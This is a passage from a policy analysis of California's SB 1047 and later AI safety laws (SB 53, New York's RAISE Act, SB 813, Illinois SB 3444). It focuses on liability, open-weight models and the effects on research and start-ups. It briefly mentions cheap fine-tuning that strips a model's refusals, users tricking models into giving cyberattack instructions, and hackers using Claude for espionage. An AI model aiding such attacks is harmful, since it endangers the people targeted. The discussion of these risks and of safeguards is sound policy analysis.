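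Both points were correct, but neither addressed Piper's question. A company with no duty to shut down other people's copies of its model could still fear a lawsuit for publishing it. Wiener's phrase "more than minimal changes" also made it sound too easy for fine-tuning to end the original developer's responsibility. The threshold in July was 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $30 million of computing power. Fine-tuning that cost $200 could have removed all of a model's refusals, and the original developer would still have been responsible.

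*Setting the Record Straight*, the reply to the members of Congress by Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, has the same weakness. Gandhi offered the $10 million rule and the limit on shutdown as evidence that the bill protected open source. But the $10 million rule mainly protected people who fine-tune other companies' models, and it did this by leaving the original developer responsible for their smaller changes, which was Meta's complaint. Mowshowitz had written in an earlier post, *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, that the safety of a model built on the largest Llama 3 was Meta's issue and not the user's.

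Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might prevent some open releases, and thought it should. He told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped a company, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." His *Guide to SB 1047* said this would happen only if the model created a serious risk of a catastrophe that criminals could not cause by other means, the developer could not reduce that risk with reasonable care, and the developer wanted to publish the weights anyway. Mowshowitz had no sympathy for a company in that position. He added that existing negligence law already made such a release unwise, so the bill would not be the real obstacle.

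This argument is convincing for a model that really is that dangerous. It also answers the complaint that the bill treated open models unfairly, because if open weights create more risk than closed ones, a neutral rule about risk will affect them more. But Mowshowitz assumed that companies and courts would be reasonably good at telling which models are dangerous. Lee's lawyers could not be sure what a jury would decide years later, so they would advise against publishing some safe models, and these would stay off the market even though nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

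Dean Ball thought the August amendments had not solved this. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and said it would make open release at the future frontier of AI difficult or impossible. He feared that developers, especially of open models, would face something close to strict liability in practice. A court could treat a good safety plan as one consideration among several, and users could already trick nearly any model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how precise the instructions had to be.

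One of the bill's factors for judging a developer's care gives Ball some support. It was how the developer's safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. In 2024 most of those developers kept their weights private and so still controlled their models after release. An open developer gives up that control, so its plan might have looked worse even if it had worked carefully. A fair-minded court could have allowed for that difference, but the bill did not require it to.

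Ball also noted that the yearly statement required a developer to assess whether its safety plan might be insufficient. A developer of open-weight models would more or less have to admit in writing that other people could remove its safeguards, and he expected prosecutors to use that admission. His worry seems reasonable, though the developer could also have used the statement to show that it had understood the problem and tested for it.

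He also complained that a technique that makes weights harder to misuse might make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and the bill did not specify how much performance a developer had to give up. Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care always involves weighing drawbacks against benefits. Mowshowitz was right about the general law, but an engineer could not have used that principle to determine whether a 5 per cent loss of performance was too much to ask.

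Ball's last objection is less persuasive. He argued that open-source software had flourished partly because its licences waive the developer's liability, and that SB 1047 undermined this protection. But a waiver would not have protected the developer from lawsuits by the victims of an attack, who had never accepted the licence.

Mowshowitz and Ball agreed on more than their tone suggests. Ball wrote that if models became too dangerous to publish, and a company might publish them anyway, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. He did not think this was the case in 2024, and he wanted evidence before the state acted. Mowshowitz thought the law had to be in place before the first such model arrived, because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published.

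### What Meta did after the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Meta went on publishing weights for a time. It released Llama 3.3 that December and two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. SB 1047 would not have covered any of them. Scout used 17 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 per cent of the bill's threshold. Meta announced a much larger model, Behemoth, at the same time but did not release it. Based on Meta's figures, training Behemoth had taken about 5 × 10^25 operations, also below the threshold.

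These releases count against the idea that the bill would have ended open-source AI at once, because companies published many models that came nowhere near its limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model, whose weights it released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, well below the bill's $100 million threshold. The releases are weaker evidence about LeCun's fear for the largest models, because Meta did not publish one above the threshold that could test it.

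Meta also adopted a policy that resembled the bill's ban on unreasonable risk. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta would withhold any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, until it had reduced the risk. This suggests that Meta did not object to SB 1047's premise that companies should sometimes withhold dangerous weights. But under its own policy, Meta decided which risks were significant, and no Attorney General could sue if it decided wrongly.

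LeCun and Lee expected the bill to push Meta towards closed models, but Meta moved that way without it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

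SB 1047 might still have led Meta to close its models sooner or give up its plan to open later ones. But if Newsom had signed the bill, LeCun's prediction would have been hard to check. If Meta had then kept Muse Spark's weights private, LeCun could have cited that as confirmation, and he would probably have been wrong about the cause. Meta had commercial reasons to keep a valuable model to itself, and competitors could learn a lot from whatever it gave away.

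Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by mid-2025 Chinese models were among the leading open-weight models anyway. If he had signed it, the bill would have appeared to cause their rise.

### Filtering the training data

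A developer may be able to make open weights safer before publishing them by removing dangerous material from the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model that material, which takes more data and skill than bringing out knowledge it already has with a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

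Filtering of this kind weakens Lee's suggestion that not publishing might be the only way to comply. A developer could have cited it as a safeguard that strangers cannot remove for $200, and the bill's August wording would have allowed courts to count it in the developer's favor. Once some developers had adopted the method, others might have struggled to argue that reasonable care did not require it.

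The study does not show that filtering would have been enough for a model covered by SB 1047, because its models were far smaller. Filtering may also work less well against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts. A model that is good at programming might work out a lot about breaking into computers without having read about attacks.

Suppose a company filters text about cyberattacks from its training data, and its covered model then solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test instead of the 80 per cent an unfiltered version would have solved. The company's lawyers would still have had to judge whether the filtered model posed an unreasonable risk. The score would not have settled that, because the bill was concerned with attacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. The company would have had to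 work out how much the model added to what skilled attackers could already do, and then decide whether it was confident enough in the answer to publish weights it could never take back.

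## Would the bill have reached academic research and start-ups?

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on very few university laboratories or start-ups, because hardly any could spend $100 million on training one model. LeCun was more worried that larger companies would stop giving them models to work with. That could have happened with the largest open-weight models, but those who predicted it in 2024 offered little evidence of how much research or business would be lost.

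### Who would have had duties

In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so $1 million bought about 10^24. The table applies this price to five projects, on the assumption that each graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip usually used to train AI models, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Project | Operations | Computing cost | Duties as a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
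| A university laboratory trains a model on 8 GPUs for 30 days | 8 × 10^21 | $8,000 | No |
| A large academic project uses 500 GPUs for four weeks | 5 × 10^23 | $500,000 | No |
| A start-up fine-tunes a covered open-weight model for hospitals | 10^24 | $1 million | No |
| A well-funded start-up trains its own model | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | No |
| A company trains a model at the frontier | 4.6 × 10^26 | $460 million | Yes |

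The academic examples are based on *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop. According to the report, many researchers would need four to eight GPUs, and few would need hundreds for weeks. Even the project with 500 GPUs would have had to be about 200 times larger to reach the threshold.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face had complained that the bill's drafters forgot about coalitions of researchers, who also train large models. The bill's definition of a developer did include groups of people "acting in concert". The bill also valued computing power at market prices, so free time on a public supercomputer would have counted at its full market value. But the best-known project of this kind, an open model called BLOOM, was far too small to be covered. More than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face,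 trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4 per cent of the bill's threshold.

The University of California might not have been covered by the bill, however much it spent. A developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ended in "any other nongovernmental organization". A public university does not fit that wording well, but the University of California's governing board is legally a corporation, and the list included corporations. As a private university, Stanford could not have argued that it was a governmental body.

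Andreessen Horowitz insisted in its letter of 2 August that the bill did apply to start-ups. It claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, since a modified copy was a "covered model derivative" and derivatives had no minimum size. Small derivatives were covered, but the duties for them fell on the developer of the original model, so the start-up in the table would have had none. The firm also counted three existing models, including Llama 3.1, as above the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, whereas Meta had trained Llama 3.1 from scratch. Nobody could have crossed it in 2024, because there was no covered model to fine-tune.

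The firm had a better point about rich start-ups, since several of its own had raised well over $100 million. But a start-up could raise that much without spending it on one model. World Labs, a start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024), and would have had to spend more than two-fifths of that on computing for a single model before the bill applied. A company that can spend that much is not the kind of business people usually have in mind when they worry about paperwork.

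Most researchers who rent computing power would not have noticed a change. The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to check a customer's identity and purpose, but only when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

### How many models crossed the threshold

Probably no model released in 2024 crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a similar amount of computing power, and Amodei said it had cost "a few $10M's to train", so it also fell below the bill's cost threshold.

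Counts for 2025 are small and uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two public models above 10^26 operations in April. Epoch AI's list from a few months later also has two models with estimates above that level: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. These cannot be the same two, because Claude Opus 4 came out in May. The list gives no estimate for several other large models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

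The number must be higher by now, but developers often publish too little for an exact count. In early 2025, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios running from 10 to 80. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed its training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. This probably reflects developers' secrecy more than the size of newer models.

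SB 1047 would have covered fewer models than these figures suggest, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. If computing prices fell as far by January 2027 as Mowshowitz expected, $100 million would buy more than 3 × 10^26 operations, and a company could train a model using twice the threshold number of operations without coming under the bill.

The $100 million floor would also have limited the effect of the "shifting threshold" that Andreessen Horowitz complained about. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the floor, which would have risen with inflation. If the agency had cut the main count from 10^26 to 10^25, a start-up that used 2 × 10^25 operations would have crossed the new line. At 2024 prices, though, it would have spent only $20 million, a fifth of the floor, so the bill would still not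 have covered it. The change could have brought in only a developer that paid more than $100 million for fewer than 10^26 operations, which is above the 2024 market rate.

When the firm wrote its letter, however, the bill's July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a regulator could in theory have lowered the operation threshold until the bill covered small companies. Wiener removed that risk three weeks later by adding the $10 million minimum.

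### Did the bill regulate research and development?

Andreessen Horowitz also objected that the bill applied to developers who never sold or released anything. The firm wrote that American technology companies had always been free to do research without much regulation until a product reached the public. LeCun made a similar complaint about regulating a basic technology.

The critics were right that the bill regulated research and development. If a company had trained a covered model only for internal research on how such a model might deceive people, the bill's duties on security, shutdown and safety planning would have applied before training started. The company would also have had to publish its safety plan, with trade secrets removed, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce all of these duties even if the company never released the model.

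After that, the company would have had to assess the model for catastrophic abilities only when it released the model or used it for something other than training and "reasonable evaluation". The ban on unreasonable risk had the same exception, so the company could have trained a model that turned out to be dangerous, and run experiments to find out why, without breaking that ban. It would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk, for example by keeping it away from the internet. If its engineers had started using the model to write the company's software, the exception would no longer have applied.

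The word "reasonable" leaves some doubt about where evaluation stops. In one project, a scientist might want to test whether a model can design a toxin, which looks like evaluation, and also use it to design a medicine, which does not. Only the developer faced this problem. The bill put no duties on people who downloaded the published weights of someone else's covered model, so a professor could have used them for any research.

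Most AI research also happens at a much smaller scale. Companies usually test a new method on small models before using it in a large training run, and the bill would not have required a safety plan for those tests.

Some critics described stricter rules than the bill contained. On 9 August CalChamber said that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The Assembly committee had removed that requirement seven weeks earlier. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing system and that no company needed a government agency's permission to train a model. Under the bill, each developer would write its own plan and could start training once the plan was in place.

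### Li's article and the replies

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, the Stanford professor Li (2024) made the best-known case that the bill would harm universities. She predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She gave the example of computer science students, who learn by studying open-weight models and already have far less data and computing power than large companies. She argued that developers would share less if they feared that someone could delete the programs they built on, and students would then have less to study.

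She also wrote that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use of their models. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus replied that they did not have to, because the bill dealt with a short list of very serious harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them. Budding coders also do not train covered models, a point Marcus did not make.

Li acknowledged that universities were below the threshold, but worried that they would cross it if governments rebalanced AI funding between companies and the public sector, as she had urged President Biden to do. Her point is fair for the future she wanted, but a university that could use $100 million of computing on one model would be in much the same position as a company that did, and she did not explain why the university's model would need less testing.

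Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) cited Li's remark about coders as an example of what it considered possibly the most widespread false claim about the bill, that it directly applied to small businesses, start-ups and academics. It found the same mistake in statements by Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress. It criticized Li's objection to the "kill switch" less, because the bill's wording on shutdown was still ambiguous when she wrote. Brookings also noted that scientists at Caltech had called it "virtually impossible" to give the proof of safety they thought the bill demanded, even though the bill's text at the time explicitly did not require full certainty.

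The Brookings check is right about direct duties, but wrong that after the August amendments the Attorney General could sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. The enrolled text still allowed injunctions before that. More importantly for LeCun, Brookings hardly examined the indirect effect on academics and start-ups. It accepted that the bill would make open release harder wherever a jury would consider a release careless, and added that existing negligence law might do the same.

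Bengio (2024) answered Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place. Like Wiener, he relied on the $100 million threshold to show that start-ups were safe. He was more candid than Wiener about open models, writing that for those much more advanced than the models of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this was right, because nobody can withdraw an open model after releasing it. Readers who share his view of the danger will agree, but he had conceded the first step of LeCun's argument.

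### Researchers on both sides

In the week that Li's article appeared, researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber reported that they objected that it would discourage the release of open models and so damage research. They also thought that forecasting AI risk and measuring "capability" were unscientific, and that the exemptions for open models would protect them only in the near term. The last objection is the strongest version of the argument about universities, because even if the bill spared the models of 2024, it might not spare the ones students would need to study in 2028.

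In September, LeCun signed a similar *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. He signed as a professor at New York University, a post he held alongside his job at Meta. The first three signatories listed were Berkeley professors. One of them, Joseph Gonzalez, added that open models were essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety".

Other academics, several of them also at Berkeley, supported the bill. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* says that many of its signatories work with open-weight models every day and that such models make some kinds of research easier. It accepts that the bill might keep a few future models closed, but argues that researchers in other fields sometimes decide an experiment is too risky and that AI researchers should expect to face that choice too. It also predicts that liability would lead to more research on testing and safeguards.

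The signatures show that people who depended on open models for their work disagreed about whether the loss would be worth it. Neither group of signatories was a representative sample, so their views may not match those of most academics.

### How much would they have lost?

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, had made the same argument as LeCun in a May 2024 paper. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that compliance costs could discourage large companies from publishing models, "depriving smaller companies of the models they need to build their businesses". To show how much others relied on such releases, it noted that people had already uploaded more than 600 modified versions of Llama 3 to Hugging Face.

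Much of the AI Alliance's statement concerned the May text's shutdown rule, which lawmakers soon rewrote, and its limited duty exemption, which they soon removed. They did not grant the Alliance's request for special exceptions for open source. In a later statement, the Alliance still warned that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on closed ones.

Start-ups depended on open models. In comments on the *Open Letter*, the head of a company that uses AI in healthcare wrote that it could not do its work without them, and the founder of another small firm called them the only way to compete with large companies. But these companies were using models available in 2024, and the bill put only later, larger models at risk.

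Many businesses don't need the weights, because they pay a developer for access to a closed model. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that he was confident the bill would not hold his company back. Paul Lekas, who represented a software trade association, replied there that Californians would lose useful AI tools because developers could not prevent every possible misuse. The bill did not require them to do so. Last's confidence is limited evidence, though, since a company that can pay for a closed model has less to fear than one that has built its product on freely available weights.

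Academics would have lost less because their hardware already limited which models they could run. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece hold only 640, so a laboratory with that hardware could run the model only in a compressed form, and might have struggled even more with a model covered by the bill. Better-equipped laboratories could have run one, however, and their research on the inner workings of large models is hard to do any other way. A coalition letter from R Street made this point about safety research in particular.

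A company that kept its largest model closed could also have published a smaller one trained on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. The bill defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a newly trained small model is probably not a copy. The company would have had to assess the large model before using it this way, but academics and start-ups could then have had much of its ability in a model they could afford to run.

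More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. This makes LeCun's fear look more serious, because academics and start-ups now have nearly the latest technology and would have more to lose. But an open model can be close to the frontier and still cost far less than $100 million to train, as DeepSeek's V3 did, and the bill would not have covered such a model.

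SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Mozilla and its co-signatories welcomed it, though they criticised much of the bill. CalCompute would have helped with the shortage of computing power that Li described, but that part of the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it. Access to GPUs also would not have replaced access to the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train.

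### Does liability deter research?

The Markup reported that more than 130 start-up founders joined Y Combinator in a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that large parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) says Encina supported this with figures for one part of the industry, which employed 111,259 people in California and generated about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax. Those figures measure what California would lose if all these companies left, but they are not evidence that any of them would leave.

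One company reported that it had already acted because of the bill. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, which is known for fine-tuning open models, wrote under the *Open Letter* that it had begun moving its offices out of California. This is better evidence than a forecast, but he was trying to persuade the governor. Moving would also have achieved little, because the bill was meant to apply to any large developer doing business in the state, and a move would not have made it easier to get open models from Meta.

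Economists have studied the question in other industries, with mixed results. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher costs were associated with more product research, presumably because companies were looking for safer designs. At very high levels, they were associated with less. This gives some support to the academics who expected liability to encourage safety research. But the companies differed in many other ways that could have affected the results, and it is hard to tell whether a small chance of a $500 million claim would amount to a low, moderate or very high liability cost.

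The closest parallel to LeCun's argument comes from medical implants. Around 1990, after the manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients began suing DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on its defence, and it and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patenting fell sharply, while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly.

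This is fairly strong evidence that liability can hurt people who are not liable. DuPont was in a position rather like Meta's, since it earned little from selling materials for implants and could be sued for a great deal, and the implant makers were like LeCun's start-ups. The comparison also fits his remark that "Meta will be fine". But the study cannot show how large the effect of SB 1047 would have been. Thousands of patients had already sued over the implants, whereas the bill concerned disasters that had never happened and allowed only the Attorney General to sue. Implant makers also had few other sources for their materials, while academics and start-ups could still have used any open model below the threshold.

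In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of raw materials for implants from most lawsuits over those implants, but patients could still sue the company that made the implant. If California had protected AI developers in the same way, victims of an attack could often have sued only the attacker.

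## Did the governor and later lawmakers accept the liability objection?

Newsom did not mention open models, harm to academic research or liability for misuse when he explained his veto. The laws that followed in California and New York left out the liability that LeCun's side had feared. They penalise a developer for failing to publish, report or follow its own safety plan, and do not make it pay for a catastrophe. But lawmakers did not protect developers from ordinary negligence suits.

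### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to regulating models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, since it would have applied strict standards to a large model answering routine questions but not to a small one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

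The closest Newsom came to addressing liability in his veto message was a call for "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not specify whether he meant criminals who misuse a model, which would fit LeCun's view of whom the law should pursue, or careless companies, which would be closer to Wiener's view.

Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how models were used resembles LeCun's earlier view that the state should regulate applications and not technology. His complaint about the bill's focus on model size conflicts with LeCun's objection that it was too broad, because a law that dealt with dangerous small models could have reached the start-ups and universities that SB 1047 did not cover. Newsom also rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

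Newsom had heard the liability objection. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) warned him of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". This was wrong about the final text, which made a developer liable only if it had broken one of the bill's rules. On 17 September Newsom told a conference that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). He was reportedly thinking particularly of the open-source community. Fear of lawsuits could cause such an effect, but so could the cost of audits and paperwork.

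Mowshowitz did not believe the reasons in the veto message. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* he argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill covering smaller models. He thought the real explanation was worry about the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mixture of these. His point about smaller models is persuasive, since Newsom had been worrying about a chilling effect less than two weeks earlier. If Mowshowitz is right, liability may have influenced the decision even though Newsom did not mention it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

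### How the two sides reacted

LeCun called the veto "sensible", according to VentureBeat's *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs, models to flourish*. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) wrote that open source had come "closer to taking a major blow than many people realize" and thanked LeCun by name. He quoted Newsom's remarks about evidence, but not the one about small models. Meta said in a statement to The Verge (*California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*) that the bill would have broken California's tradition of fostering open-source development.

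Neither Ng nor Meta mentioned liability on this occasion, though both had complained about it before. Lav Varshney, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told VentureBeat that the original developer should share responsibility with those who fine-tune its model to do things it could not have imagined. The bill already did this for expensive fine-tuning, so his objection applies better to cheap fine-tuning.

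Some people who followed the bill closely doubted that the veto had helped open source much. Mowshowitz expected rules about particular uses to burden open models more than SB 1047 would have. Dean Ball supported the veto but shared some of this worry. He noted that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and feared that other regulation would take the same approach. This is also a problem for LeCun's position, because start-ups mostly build applications, and a law that regulates applications may affect them more directly than one that regulates the training of $100 million models.

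Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto left the most powerful AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be changed. He did not discuss liability or open models, but Newsom's message had made no argument about either.

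### SB 53 and the end of "liability" in California's bill

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on the largest AI models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency. The next month Wiener expanded SB 53, until then mainly a whistleblower protection bill, and ended a message about the changes with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

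Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers whose yearly revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

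SB 53 doesn't impose a general duty to take reasonable care or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its penalties apply only to large developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, make misleading statements, or violate their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

In the electricity grid example, the careless developer cancelled the safety tests it had promised. Under SB 1047, it could have faced a $15 million penalty and a claim for the $600 million of damage. SB 53 provides no way to recover the $600 million, but the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, whether or not an attack followed, and perhaps another $1 million if the developer had published a false account of its tests.

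The attack would not count as a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, because the damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold and cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The law covers misuse by a person mainly where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

SB 53's $1 million penalty is for breaking the law's rules, not for causing deaths, so a developer that followed all the rules would owe nothing under it, however many people died. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* misread the $1 million as the maximum fine for causing a mass-casualty event, and calculated this as $20,000 for each of 50 lives.

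Victims could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 preserves all rights and remedies under existing law. SB 53 may even help them, since a plan that the developer published but ignored would be useful evidence of carelessness, and a lawyer could quote the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Wiener's office was therefore careful to say, in *What They Are Saying*, that SB 53 imposed no *new* liability for harms caused by AI.

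The change was large for open-weight models because SB 53 lets developers decide in their own frameworks which risks are too high. A company that has promised to withhold dangerous weights, as Meta did in 2025, could pay a penalty for breaking that promise. But it could change the promise if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 has no special exemption for academic research. It also sets no minimum training cost, so a university that trained a model above the threshold, which is unlikely, would have to publish a basic report about it and report safety incidents. A rich private university such as Stanford might also count as a large developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million. But people who only download and study somebody else's model have no duties under the law.

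Newsom signed SB 53 even though it uses the same count of operations as SB 1047 and depends no more on where people use a model. The size test alone was evidently not enough to make him refuse a bill, though he could reasonably tolerate a crude threshold in a law that demanded much less. It is harder to tell which of the provisions missing from SB 53 led him to veto SB 1047, because Wiener dropped the duty of care, the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the damages claim together.

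Wiener had defended SB 1047 after the veto, so he probably left liability out to get a bill signed, not because LeCun had convinced him. He had adopted "no liability" by July, before the final bargaining in August and September, when lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed compulsory outside audits. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in discussions over those changes. Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which. Lobbying in those weeks may explain the smaller fines but cannot explain the missing liability, which may well be due to the opposition to SB 1047 the year before.

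LeCun continued to warn that regulation threatened open-source models, which had been his main fear in 2024. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign, Senator Chris Murphy called for national AI rules. LeCun replied on X that Murphy was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. He was talking about national regulation, not SB 53.

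### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul answered with a near copy of SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. She signed the RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the penalties apply to failures to report and to false statements, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. Legislators kept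 a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and won a new oversight office. The Act also exempts universities doing academic research, which California's law does not.

Hochul said she objected to the original bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same complaint about phrases such as "unreasonable risk". But someone can object to vague rules and still think a developer should pay for harm it carelessly causes. Industry also lobbied against the New York bill, so the final text is at least partly a compromise.

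### Audits as evidence

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that revisited the idea of audits, which had been dropped from SB 53. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to use these organisations.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have let approved bodies certify AI systems, and certification might have protected a developer in a civil suit, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no such protection. In a suit over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the jury a good audit as evidence of care, and the victims could answer that the auditors had missed something obvious. Ignoring a standard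 does not by itself make a developer liable.

This could ease one of the better objections to SB 1047, that no developer could know in advance what a court would regard as careful. It would do so only gradually, because nobody has yet written the approval criteria. Even with recognised tests, juries would still have to decide whether a developer had responded sensibly to the results.

### A proposal to remove liability

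In February 2026, Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which is much closer to what opponents of liability might want. The bill would protect developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are those involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes the bill in detail.

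Under this rule, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for the worst disasters. If its model helped a criminal make a chemical weapon that badly injured 50 people, they could sue for ordinary negligence. If the weapon badly injured 150, the protection would apply, and they would have to prove that the developer was at least reckless. It is hard to see a reason to protect a developer more when more people are hurt, except to spare it claims that could bankrupt it.

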